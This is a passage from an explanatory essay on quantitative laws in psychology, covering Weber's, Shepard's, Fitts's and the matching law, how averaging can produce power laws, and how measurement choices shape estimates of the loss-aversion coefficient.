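Worsley and colleagues obtained 40 estimates of the exponent from 29 species, ranging from roundworms to mammals. The average was 0.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.29, so on average the animals followed Weber's law. But only 13 of the estimates approximately fitted it. Eight were near misses and ten were opposite misses. In three, the animals became better at telling stimuli apart as they grew larger, and the remaining six showed no reliable effect of magnitude. Almost none of this variation looked like sampling error, and neither the sense involved nor the type of task explained it.

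An average close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that any particular species follows the law. Some of the scatter may arise because the researchers had to estimate the exponent from experiments designed for other purposes. But honeybees and bumblebees are clear exceptions, since they respond only to the absolute difference in concentration when choosing between two sugar solutions.

Weber's law can also hold for only some uses of a sense. People follow it when they judge an object's size or pretend to grasp the object. When they actually grasp it, their grip adjusts to size differences smaller than they could perceive under the law, according to *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions*. Some researchers think this happens because people aim their fingers at positions on the object without using its size. If so, grasping would not be an exception to the law, because the law would not apply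 to it.

### From noticeable differences to sensations

Weber's law describes which differences people notice, but not how strong a sensation feels. Fechner tried to get from one to the other by assuming that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. With a Weber fraction of 0.02, there are about 35 noticeable steps between 100 and 200 grams, and another 35 between 200 and 400. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount of felt heaviness, which makes sensation a logarithmic function of the stimulus:

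M = c log S

M is the strength of the sensation, S is the strength of the stimulus and c is a constant. Fechner's assumption is open to question. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) points out that later mathematical work on building psychological scales from small differences gives logarithms no special status.

In the 1950s S. S. Stevens tried to measure sensations more directly by asking people to rate how strong a stimulus felt. In *Psychophysics* (1975) he described his lifelong search for a general equation relating sensation to stimulus. His candidate was a power law:

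M = c Sᵅ

The exponent α differs greatly between senses. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) gives 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. Doubling the light's intensity therefore makes it look only about 26 per cent brighter, while doubling the shock makes it feel about 11 times as strong. Fechner's equation can't describe the shock, because a logarithm grows more slowly as the stimulus gets stronger.

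Stevens thought he had refuted Fechner. Zhou and colleagues argue that both were partly right, because the brain's response to a stimulus is noisy. Someone notices a change if it alters the average response by enough to stand out from the noise:

sensitivity = rate of change of the average response / size of the noise

Suppose the average response follows Stevens's power law, Sᵅ, and the noise grows in proportion to it. The sensitivity is then proportional to αSᵅ⁻¹ / Sᵅ, or α/S. Doubling the stimulus therefore halves the sensitivity, which is Weber's law, and this is true for any exponent. For the electric shock, the response rises steeply, but so does the noise. Fechner's logarithm may still describe how people compare two clearly different stimuli, rather than how they rate each one separately.

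Zhou and colleagues tested a more general version on sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound. They predicted people's ratings of intensity from how well people could detect small changes, and the predictions fitted well. However, they adjusted several constants to fit the ratings, so the test was less strict than predicting the ratings without such adjustments. They also assumed that a rating directly reflects the average response in the brain.

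Their analysis also shows that Weber's law reveals little about the mind, because different mechanisms would produce it. The response could be logarithmic with constant noise, or it could grow in proportion to the stimulus, with noise that grows too.

### Number judgements in the Amazon

Weber's law also applies to numbers when people don't have time to count. At a glance, people can tell 10 dots from 20 about as easily as 20 from 40, but they struggle to tell 20 from 22. Researchers call this ability the approximate number system. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* reports that researchers have found the pattern in infants, in Western adults and in remote cultures. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same pattern in other vertebrates.

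Some Amazonian languages have very few number words, so their speakers provide a good test of whether estimating quantities depends on counting. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, studied speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for numbers above five. The speakers could compare and add approximate quantities far larger than five, but they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. The findings suggest people can estimate numbers without words for them, but need a counting system for exact arithmetic.

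The Mundurukú also differ from educated Westerners in how they place numbers on a line. Harvard (2008) reported that Mundurukú adults and children spaced small numbers further apart than large ones, roughly on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint between 1 and 10 is about 3 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.5 on a ruler. The researchers concluded that people everywhere tend to relate numbers to space, but that spacing them evenly depends partly on education.

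*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 speakers of Awetý, a language spoken by a community of about 365 people in Brazil, with 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. Participants saw groups of blue and yellow dots for 0.6 seconds and were asked which colour had more. Speakers of the two languages performed comparably. Earlier work had reported five or ten terms in the Awetý counting system, but this study found exactly twenty, and found that Awetý speakers can handle exact numbers up to 20.

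The study supports the claim that both groups have the ability, but 12 people in each group are too few to show that it is equally precise in both, as an accessibility universal would require. Exact number skills clearly vary, even within a society. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues report that among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch to estimating on harder tasks when quantities exceeded their own highest count.

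### Shepard's law of generalisation

Someone who gets sick after eating a red berry will probably avoid other red berries, and may be a little wary of orange ones. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far people and other animals extend what they have learned about one thing to another:

g = e⁻ᵇᵈ

Here g is the strength of generalisation, d is the psychological distance between the two things and b determines how quickly generalisation falls. If b is 1, generalisation falls to 37 per cent at a distance of one unit, 14 per cent at two and 5 per cent at three. Shepard intended the law to hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe.

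Psychological distance can differ from physical distance. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but they look fairly similar. Shepard worked out psychological distances with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the pairs people find most similar are closest together. The same judgements determine both the distance and the similarity, but the version he used assumes only that similarity falls with distance, and leaves the shape of the curve open.

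Most early tests used simple stimuli such as colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They analysed 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were and collected 390,819 judgements about generalisation, such as how likely one animal was to have a made-up enzyme if another animal had it. Each set of 120 pictures has 7,140 pairs, but the map had only four dimensions, so the researchers could not simply arrange the pictures to produce the curve they wanted.

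They then compared how much of the variation in people's answers different curves explained, where 1 would be all of it:

| Judgement | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of animals | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of fruits | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of vegetables | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Enzyme in animals | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Enzyme in fruits | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
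| Enzyme in vegetables | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The low figures for the enzyme question partly reflect noisy answers. On similarity, the exponential curve fits clearly better than the straight line but barely better than the quadratic. A quadratic curve eventually turns upwards, which would mean that very different things start to seem alike again, so the exponential makes more sense as a general law. Even so, the data are better evidence that generalisation falls steeply and then levels off than that it follows this exact equation.

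The rate of decline, b, ranged from about 1.5 for the enzyme question about animals to 3.2 for the similarity of fruits. The law's form may therefore be universal even though the constant depends on the material and the question. All the participants lived in the United States, and Marjieh and colleagues say the law still needs cross-cultural tests. It has had some tests in other species, since Shepard's evidence included pigeons' responses to colours.

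### Fitts's law

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found that people take longer to reach targets that are further away or smaller, according to a simple equation:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

T is the movement time, D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. Fitts called the logarithm, which is in bits, the index of difficulty. A target 10 millimetres wide and 160 millimetres away has a difficulty of 5 bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width raises this to 6 bits. If b is 0.1 seconds per bit, either change adds a tenth of a second to the movement time. Doubling both the distance and the width makes no difference.

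The equation usually fits very well. In *Unifying Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off and Cost-Benefit Trade-Off in Human Reaching Movements*, a closely related version explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in average movement times. The law applies to people who are trying to be quick, and it works less well for very easy targets. The original formula gives a negative difficulty if the target is so wide that the pointer starts inside it. Many researchers now use log₂(D/W + 1), which avoids this problem, as *Controlling a Mouse Pointer with a Single-Channel EEG Sensor* explains.

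Guiard and Olafsdottir (2011) argue in *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty* that no movement has zero difficulty, so the constant a should not be read as the time such a movement would take. In the newer formula, for instance, the difficulty is zero only if the distance is zero, and then there is no movement to make. They call the law an "empirical rule of thumb".

Both constants vary from person to person and from device to device. *Validation of a mechanism to balance exercise difficulty in robot-assisted upper-extremity rehabilitation* uses them as an indicator of how well a stroke patient can currently reach. Therapists can then use the constants to follow the patient's recovery and adjust the exercises. This works because the form of the equation stays the same across people.

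### The matching law

The matching law describes how animals divide their behaviour between two sources of reward. Richard Herrnstein discovered it in pigeons in 1961:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the rates at which the animal chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which it receives rewards from each. A pigeon that gets 75 per cent of its food from the left key should make 75 per cent of its pecks there. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports approximate matching in species from fruit flies to humans.

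According to Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, exact matching appears mainly when a reward becomes available at each option after a varying interval and stays there until the animal collects it. It then makes sense to visit the poorer option occasionally, because a reward may be waiting, and matching is at or near the best strategy. If each choice instead produced a reward with a fixed probability, the best strategy would be to choose the better option every time.

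Even under the favourable arrangement, animals often switch too much, which brings their choices closer to an even split. Researchers call this undermatching. They often discourage it by withholding rewards for a short time after each switch, so some of the law's precision comes from the design of the experiment. A more general version of the equation allows for undermatching:

log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + log b

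The constant b measures a bias towards one option, such as a preference for the left side. The constant a measures sensitivity to reward, and strict matching requires it to be 1. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical value of about 0.8 for animals. If one option provides three times as many rewards as the other and there is no bias, an animal with a sensitivity of 0.8 will choose it about 71 per cent of the time, rather than the 75 per cent that strict matching predicts.

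People can be much less sensitive. In a card game in *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, healthy controls had an average sensitivity of 0.37, which means choosing the better option only about 60 per cent of the time in the same example. *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice* reanalysed 311 human data sets from 25 studies and confirmed that people often depart from the law. The paper attributes much of the gap between humans and other animals to differences in method. This is plausible because animals often get far more practice. Kubanek and Snyder's monkeys trained for four to six months, whereas a human volunteer may spend an hour on the task.

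Individual animals also differ greatly. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* fitted the general equation to each rat in a gambling task. Many of the uninjured rats responded strongly to the rewards, but some were indifferent to them and others preferred the less rewarding options. The equation described only a small subset of the animals well. Adding constants let it fit more behaviour, but a rat that prefers the worse option isn't following the matching law in any useful sense.

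### How averaging can create a law

When individuals differ in this way, their average can follow an equation that describes none of them. The best-known example is the "power law of practice", in which the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of times a person has practised it. Under a power law, the percentage improvement from each session gets smaller, whereas under an exponential law each session removes the same percentage of the time a person could still save.

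Three hypothetical people each start 100 seconds slower than their eventual best time. Each session reduces Ann's delay to 20 per cent of its previous value, Ben's to 60 per cent and Cal's to 90 per cent, so all three follow exact exponential curves.

| Session | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Power curve, 100 × N⁻⁰·⁸³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
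| 3 | 4 | 36 | 81 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 65.6 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 59.0 | 22.3 | 22.6 |

The average is almost exactly a power curve, although no one in the group follows one. It falls quickly at first because Ann is improving fast. Once she has almost stopped improving, most of the decline comes from Cal, and the average falls slowly. An exponential curve with the same start and end would be at about 74 seconds in the second session, far above the average of 57.

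Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showed in 2000 that averaging learners' data can change which curve fits best. They reanalysed 40 data sets from 24 experiments with 475 learners. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that an exponential curve fitted individual learners better in more than 80 per cent of cases, while a power curve fitted the averaged data better. That paper found a similar pattern in its own data on how people forget a position sensed through their balance. For individuals, the power curve's error was on average 31 per cent larger than the exponential's, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers fitted a single curve to everyone's data together.

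The exponential may not be the best description of learning either. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a "delayed exponential", in which learning starts slowly and then speeds up, fitted best in a clear majority of tasks. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 individual curves with 500 measurements each and found that several power curves joined together fitted much better than one. Performance often dropped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as might happen if people had switched to a better strategy. If so, no single smooth curve would describe a person's learning.

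An average can also mislead when people drop out. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) followed pupils in Chinese classrooms as they practised musical pitches. Average accuracy rose from 0.656 on the first attempt to 0.727 on the thirtieth. But fewer pupils contributed to the later figures, and those who kept practising may have been better to begin with. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve using only the cases that reached at least 30 attempts, about 12 per cent of the total.

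The same caution applies to Shepard's law. The people who answered Marjieh and colleagues' enzyme question each rated at most 200 pairs, so the resulting curves describe groups rather than individuals. If each person's generalisation declines exponentially but at a different rate, the group's curve won't be exactly exponential.

### Laws of minds or laws of tasks

One possible reason such different animals follow similar equations is that they face similar problems with limited resources. The theory of efficient coding applies this idea to the senses. A nervous system can distinguish only a limited number of levels of a stimulus, so it should use most of them for the most common values.

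If the probability of meeting a stimulus of size s is proportional to 1/s, sizes between 1 and 2 are as common as sizes between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. A perceptual system with a limited number of levels then works best when each doubling gets the same number of them, which produces a logarithmic scale and therefore Weber's law. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites biological evidence for this account from flies' light-sensitive cells and primates' judgements of number.

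The explanation works only if stimuli have a particular distribution. According to *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, a logarithmic scale is best only when probabilities fall as 1/s. If some kind of stimulus has a different distribution, efficient coding predicts a departure from Weber's law, which might explain some of the animal data that don't fit the law. A researcher could test this by measuring the sugar concentrations that bees encounter in flowers and checking whether they predict the bees' unusual sensitivity. On this account, Weber's law, like Roberts's salty sea, depends on facts about the environment that could have been different.

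Shepard also derived his law from a problem that any intelligent animal faces. An animal that has found one poisonous berry doesn't know how wide the range of poisonous berries is. The more another berry differs from the first, the fewer of the possible ranges include both. Shepard showed that, under many different assumptions about these ranges, generalisation should fall roughly exponentially with distance.

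Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi reached the same curve by another route in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, where they measured psychological distance by the information needed to turn one item into another. In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) argues that the law needs even fewer assumptions, because any reasonable perceptual scale must be shift-invariant, meaning that adding a constant to every distance doesn't change the pattern. An exponential curve has this property, because adding 5 to every distance multiplies every value by e⁻⁵. If Frank is right, we can learn very little about how minds work from the exponential form. But whether people's perceptual scales have this property is an empirical question, and the near tie between the exponential and quadratic curves for photographs doesn't settle it.

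Fitts's law has a similar explanation in terms of limited information. *Evaluation of the Leap Motion Controller as a New Contact-Free Pointing Device* describes the usual analogy, in which the motor system is a communication channel that can carry only so many bits per second. A small, distant target requires more bits, so reaching it takes longer. The law doesn't seem to require a human mind. In *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, a simulated arm learned to reach for targets by trial and error, and its typical movement times also increased roughly linearly with the difficulty of the reach.

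If the task alone produced these laws, changing the task should change the behaviour. Kubanek and Snyder tested this with the matching law by giving two monkeys a task in which they would have earned more juice by choosing the richer option more often than matching requires. The monkeys still matched. When the richer option gave three times as much juice on average, strict matching required choosing it 75 per cent of the time, and they chose it 73.5 and 71.9 per cent of the time. When it gave one and a half times as much, matching required 60 per cent, and they chose it 60.0 and 61.6 per cent of the time.

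Kubanek and Snyder used a computer model to investigate why the monkeys did not earn more. The model earned substantially more when it could respond more sharply to small differences in value between the options. But because nerve cells are noisy, sharper comparisons required exponentially more of them in the simulations. The monkeys may therefore have used a strategy that was good enough and needed far fewer nerve cells. The evidence from only two animals is suggestive at best, but it implies that matching depends on the limits of the brain as well as on the task, so a different brain facing the same choices might not match.

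## How loss aversion is defined and measured

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced loss aversion in 1979 as part of prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. Like Weber's law and Fitts's law, it has an equation with a constant. The constant is the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, which is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Some researchers put its average at about 2, which would mean losses count twice as much as equal gains. Others get almost exactly 1, which would mean no loss aversion. Much of the difference comes from how they measure it.

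### The value function

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, which is often what they already have. An employee who expected a bonus of 1,000 dollars may count a bonus of 600 as a loss. A value function converts gains and losses into subjective values:

v(x) = xᵅ if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ if x is below zero

Here x is the change from the reference point. If the exponents α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With those estimates, a 100-dollar gain has a value of 57.5 and a 100-dollar loss a value of −129.5.

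The value of a bet that wins G with probability p, and otherwise loses L, is:

V = w⁺(p) v(G) + w⁻(1 − p) v(−L)

The w terms are decision weights, which depend on the probabilities but can differ from them. For example, people may treat a 1 per cent chance as if it were larger. The person accepts the bet if V is above zero.

If value is linear (both exponents are 1) and a person gives equal weight to the two sides of a coin, she accepts a 50-50 bet whenever G is greater than λL. If her λ is 2.25, she needs a prize of more than 225 dollars to risk losing 100.

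λ can be measured only with bets that mix gains and losses. Suppose someone has to choose between losing 100 dollars for sure and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. Doubling λ makes both options twice as bad, so it can't change which one they prefer. And λ doesn't appear in choices between only gains.

### Rival definitions

The same choice can imply different values of λ, because λ depends on the other parts of the formula. Someone who needs a prize of at least 200 dollars to risk losing 100 on a coin flip has a λ of 2 if value is linear and the two outcomes have equal weights. With exponents of 0.88, his λ is 1.84. If he also gives the chance of winning a weight of 0.42 and the chance of losing a weight of 0.45, it falls to 1.72.

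Researchers also disagree about how to define λ. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) describes several definitions. Kahneman and Tversky's original definition requires a loss to outweigh a gain of the same size, at every size. Their 1992 definition compares a loss and a gain of one unit of money. In 2005, Köbberling and Wakker proposed comparing the value function's slope just below and just above the reference point.

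These definitions agree if value is linear, but they can diverge widely if the exponents for gains and losses differ. Imagine a woman who values a gain of x dollars at x⁰·⁸ and a loss of x dollars at −2x:

| What the definition compares | Her λ |
|---|---|
| A loss and a gain of 1 dollar | 2 |
| A loss and a gain of 1 cent | 0.80 |
| A loss and a gain of 100 dollars | 5.0 |
| The slopes on either side of the reference point | 0 |

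Under the 1992 definition, she is loss averse if the researcher records her choices in dollars and loss tolerant if he records them in cents. The last figure is 0 because her value function for gains becomes infinitely steep as the gain approaches zero. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving gains and losses the same exponent, as many do, but this assumption about people may be wrong.

Some definitions of loss aversion give no coefficient. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) discusses conditions that a person either meets or fails. One is that she turns down every 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount. A stricter one is that she dislikes such bets more as the stakes rise.

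### Where 2.25 came from

The best-known estimate of λ comes from 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast. Tversky and Kahneman asked them to choose between hypothetical lotteries over three sessions. Brown and colleagues point out that the 1992 paper gave the median, 2.25, but no mean or measure of how much the students differed.

Economists have used the figure ever since, especially in simulations of financial markets. Nicholas Barberis and colleagues, who had used it themselves, conceded in 2020 that it was almost 30 years old and came from a small number of people. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), an economics experiment that measured λ with two lists of bets, still uses it as a benchmark. On each list, more than a quarter of the participants switched between accepting and refusing more than once as the possible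 loss grew, so their answers don't give a single λ.

### Three averages from overlapping evidence

A meta-analysis combines many studies, so it should give a better estimate than a sample of 25 students, but its result depends on which studies it includes. The largest is Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, the published version of the 2021 working paper. They collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Their sources included laboratory experiments, surveys about transport, stock prices and television game shows.

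Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) were much more selective in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*. According to Brown and colleagues, the meta-analysis included only published experiments with mixed bets for which the raw data could be obtained, which left 17 articles. Walasek and colleagues then fitted the same version of prospect theory to every data set, instead of averaging numbers that other researchers had calculated in different ways. Their mean loss aversion coefficient was 1.31.

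Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif reanalyzed the data that Brown and colleagues had collected, looking at experiments in which the gains and losses were equal in size and did not appear in order. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports their result as 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1.

| Evidence included | Average λ | Prize needed to risk 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
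| 607 estimates of many kinds | 1.955 | 196 dollars |
| Raw data from 17 articles, all fitted with one model | 1.31 | 131 dollars |
| Equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order | 1.07 | 107 dollars |

If value is linear and both outcomes get equal decision weights, the first estimate implies that a typical person would turn down a coin toss to win 150 dollars or lose 100, while the other two imply that she would accept it.

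The first average has the broadest evidence behind it, and 93.9 per cent of the estimates in the working paper were above 1. But if most experimenters offer larger gains than losses, and this raises λ, averaging more of their studies will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design made much difference to λ. The reanalysis suggests that at least one combination does, although a nonsignificant result from part of the data can't show that λ is exactly 1.

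The way researchers average λ can also change the result. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of two people, one who weights losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who does the reverse (λ = 0.5). Their mean λ is 1.25, which looks like loss aversion even though their tendencies cancel out. In the working paper by Brown and colleagues, the mean of the raw estimates was 1.97 and the median was 1.69.

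Zeif and Yechiam also report that only six of the 19 data sets in the selective meta-analysis showed significant loss aversion, though some of the other 13 may have been too small to detect it. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* describes the evidence for a λ of around 2 as robust, citing the largest meta-analysis. That is too confident, because the average λ falls to 1.31 in the studies whose raw data researchers could check. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, gathered 812 estimates of prospect theory's constants from 166 papers and found that people's measured attitudes to risk depend systematically on the procedure.

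### The range of amounts

In 2007 Sabrina Tom and colleagues scanned people's brains while they accepted or rejected coin-toss bets. Possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses up to $20, and the median λ was 1.93. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) suspected that the unequal ranges had produced this figure.

According to a theory called decision by sampling, people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts that come to mind. If those are 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50 dollars, then 12 dollars is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. In the brain-scanning study, a loss of 10 dollars and a gain of 20 dollars were each about halfway up their respective ranges. Under this theory, the two should therefore feel equally large, which gives a λ of 2.

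To test this, Walasek and Stewart randomly assigned people to different ranges. Each person judged 64 even bets online, or 256 in the laboratory, where the experimenters played one bet for a tenth of its stated amounts. These were the median coefficients:

| Largest gain | Largest loss | First online experiment | Online repeat | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | Not tested |
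| 40 | 40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

People appeared loss averse when the range of gains was larger than the range of losses, and slightly loss tolerant when the range of losses was larger. When the ranges were equal, loss aversion disappeared online and was weak in the laboratory.

The results match the theory in direction but not always in size. Reversing the ranges should have brought λ down to 0.5, but it never fell below 0.81. In another experiment, λ was 2.28 when gains went up to 60 dollars and losses to 20. When the two ranges were swapped, λ was 1.01, while the theory predicts a value of about a third. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people may have rejected most of the bets with the swapped ranges because they were so bad.

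They estimated how strongly each person's choices responded to an extra dollar of loss and to an extra dollar of gain, then divided the first by the second to get λ. A separate constant captured any general tendency to accept or reject gambles. Their λ therefore also differs slightly from the smallest acceptable prize, because someone who responds equally to losses and gains but dislikes gambling will have a λ of 1 and may still turn down an even bet.

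The coefficients may also have differed simply because the groups judged different bets. *Losing my loss aversion* provides better evidence on this. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020) repeated the experiment and looked separately at three even bets that every group saw. People accepted these bets 30 per cent of the time when their other bets offered larger gains than losses, and 66 per cent of the time when their other bets had larger losses. Because the three bets were identical for every group, the surrounding bets must have changed how people judged them.

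### Order and position in a list

Many experimenters measure λ with a list of gambles in which the prize stays the same and the possible loss grows. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) used such lists in *Moderating Loss Aversion* to answer critics who doubted that loss aversion exists. Their five samples totaled 17,720 people, including over 3,000 millionaires, and were far more varied than the usual student samples. In one sample, 360 car buyers considered coin tosses in which they could win 6 euros or lose an amount between 2 and 7 euros. Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing 6 by the smallest loss that a person refused to risk, so someone who would risk 2 euros but not 3 had a λ of 2.

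Loss aversion appeared at every level of knowledge and experience, although people who knew more about a subject showed less of it. According to Zeif and Yechiam, the average λ was above 1 in every study of risky choices and above 2.25 in most of them.

Zeif and Yechiam argue that the lists produced much of this. One list offered an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 10, 25, 50 or 100. The possible scores are very lopsided:

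| Losses the person will risk | λ |
|---|---|
| None of them | 10 |
| 10 dollars | 4 |
| 10 and 25 dollars | 2 |
| 10, 25 and 50 dollars | 1.33 |
| All four | 0 |

A person who picked one of these five patterns at random would have an expected λ of 3.47, well above the well-known estimate of 2.25, even with no attitude to losses. A steadily growing list may also encourage people to treat it as a multiple-choice question and accept only the bet with the best terms.

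They then reran the tasks with online volunteers. With the original amounts, they reproduced the original finding, and fewer than a quarter of people accepted an even bet of 6 dollars. The average λ was 1.59 when losses grew steadily and 1.32 when the same bets came in random order.

Later experiments also balanced the amounts, pairing a 6-dollar prize with losses of 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 dollars.

| Version of the task | Accepted the even bet | Average λ |
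|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars, original amounts | 22.8% | 1.46 |
| 6 dollars, balanced and in random order | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| 6 dollars, balanced, with real payments | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| 40 dollars, balanced | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| 100 dollars, balanced | 33.5% | 1.64 |

*Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records the outcome of these reruns as "mixed". That seems fair, since the original result replicated under the original conditions but disappeared for small bets under other conditions.

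The balanced task may be biased too, because a range centred on equal gains and losses could pull people's answers towards 1, just as a lopsided range pulls them away from it. Zeif and Yechiam also looked at people who saw the even bet of 6 dollars first, so no earlier bet could have influenced them. Even in the version with the original amounts, 53 per cent of them accepted it. Only a few dozen people saw that bet first, so the figure is imprecise, but it is much closer to the results of the balanced task than to those of the original list.

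Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, had already found that a bet's place in a list affects how many people choose it. Their students chose between a small even bet of 2 shekels and a larger bet that could lose 10. Thirty-four per cent chose the larger bet with a prize of 10 when it was the worst on a list with prizes from 10 to 22 shekels, and 62 per cent chose it when it was in the middle of a list with prizes from 4 to 16.

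### Inertia and the default

In most of these experiments, refusing the bet leaves things as they are, so a person might refuse because losses weigh heavily on her or because she sees no good reason to act.

Ert and Erev separated the two possibilities by changing the wording. They offered students an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agorot (10 Israeli shekels, then worth about 2.70 dollars). When they asked students whether they wanted to play, 32 per cent said yes. When they asked students to choose between the bet and zero for certain, 49 per cent took the bet. When they described the same stake as 10 shekels, about half accepted with either wording, so the default mattered only when the numbers looked large.

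Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that belief in loss aversion has persisted despite evidence against it. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal's doubts began when most participants in his mug experiments didn't care much about the mugs, and he wondered whether they were refusing to trade out of inertia. People who are indifferent between a mug and some money tend to keep whichever they have. This can produce the endowment effect, in which owners seem to value the mug more than buyers do, even if nobody gives extra weight to losses. Likewise, someone who is indifferent to an even bet may decline it because that is easier.

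Several psychologists replied to Gal and Rucker. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, accepted that loss aversion is less robust and less universal than researchers had assumed, and that the endowment effect has other possible explanations, but they thought Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion. Inertia can explain a choice between two options that a person finds about equally good, but it explains much less well why people often turn down an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100.

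In a reply also called *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins and colleagues (2018) questioned whether keeping things as they are is neutral. Someone who is unhappy with her situation may see staying the same as a failure. She may also have more than one reference point at once, such as what she has and what she hoped to have. If so, researchers can't tell what counts as a loss for her just from what she owns.

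Mrkva and colleagues tried to test inertia against their own account, in which people who know little about a choice form their preferences on the spot and tend to think about the possible loss first. They reasoned that long experience with a product should make people more attached to the status quo, so if inertia explained the results, experienced people should look more loss averse. Experienced people instead looked less loss averse, which counts against one version of the inertia account. Gal could reply that experienced people have clearer preferences, and that inertia has most influence on people who are indifferent between the options.

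People sometimes seem to refuse very good bets because refusing is the default. Ert and Erev compare two studies of an even chance to win 2,000 dollars or lose 500. In one, 45 per cent of participants said they would play the bet, while in the other, 78 per cent preferred it to a certain zero. The bet is worth 750 dollars on average, so if inertia explains the difference, it is far stronger than a mild reluctance to act.

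However, inertia can't account for everything called loss aversion. When one of Zeif and Yechiam's experiments replaced "accept or reject" with a choice between the bet and zero, the average λ for small bets fell only from 1.00 to 0.84. Two thirds of their participants turned down an even bet of 100 dollars, although refusing it was not the default. Walasek and Stewart's coefficients were well above 1 when gains ranged more widely than losses, even though their method set aside any general tendency to refuse.

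### Stake size

In prospect theory, λ is the same for a loss of 6 dollars as for a loss of 100. Small bets are an especially good test of loss aversion because the usual economic explanation of caution hardly applies to them. Economists traditionally assume that people avoid risk because an extra dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor. A few dollars barely change anybody's wealth, so on this view people should be close to indifferent about small even bets. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that using this view to explain caution about small bets has implausible consequences. If it were the only source of caution, anyone who always refused an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11 would also have to refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining any amount.

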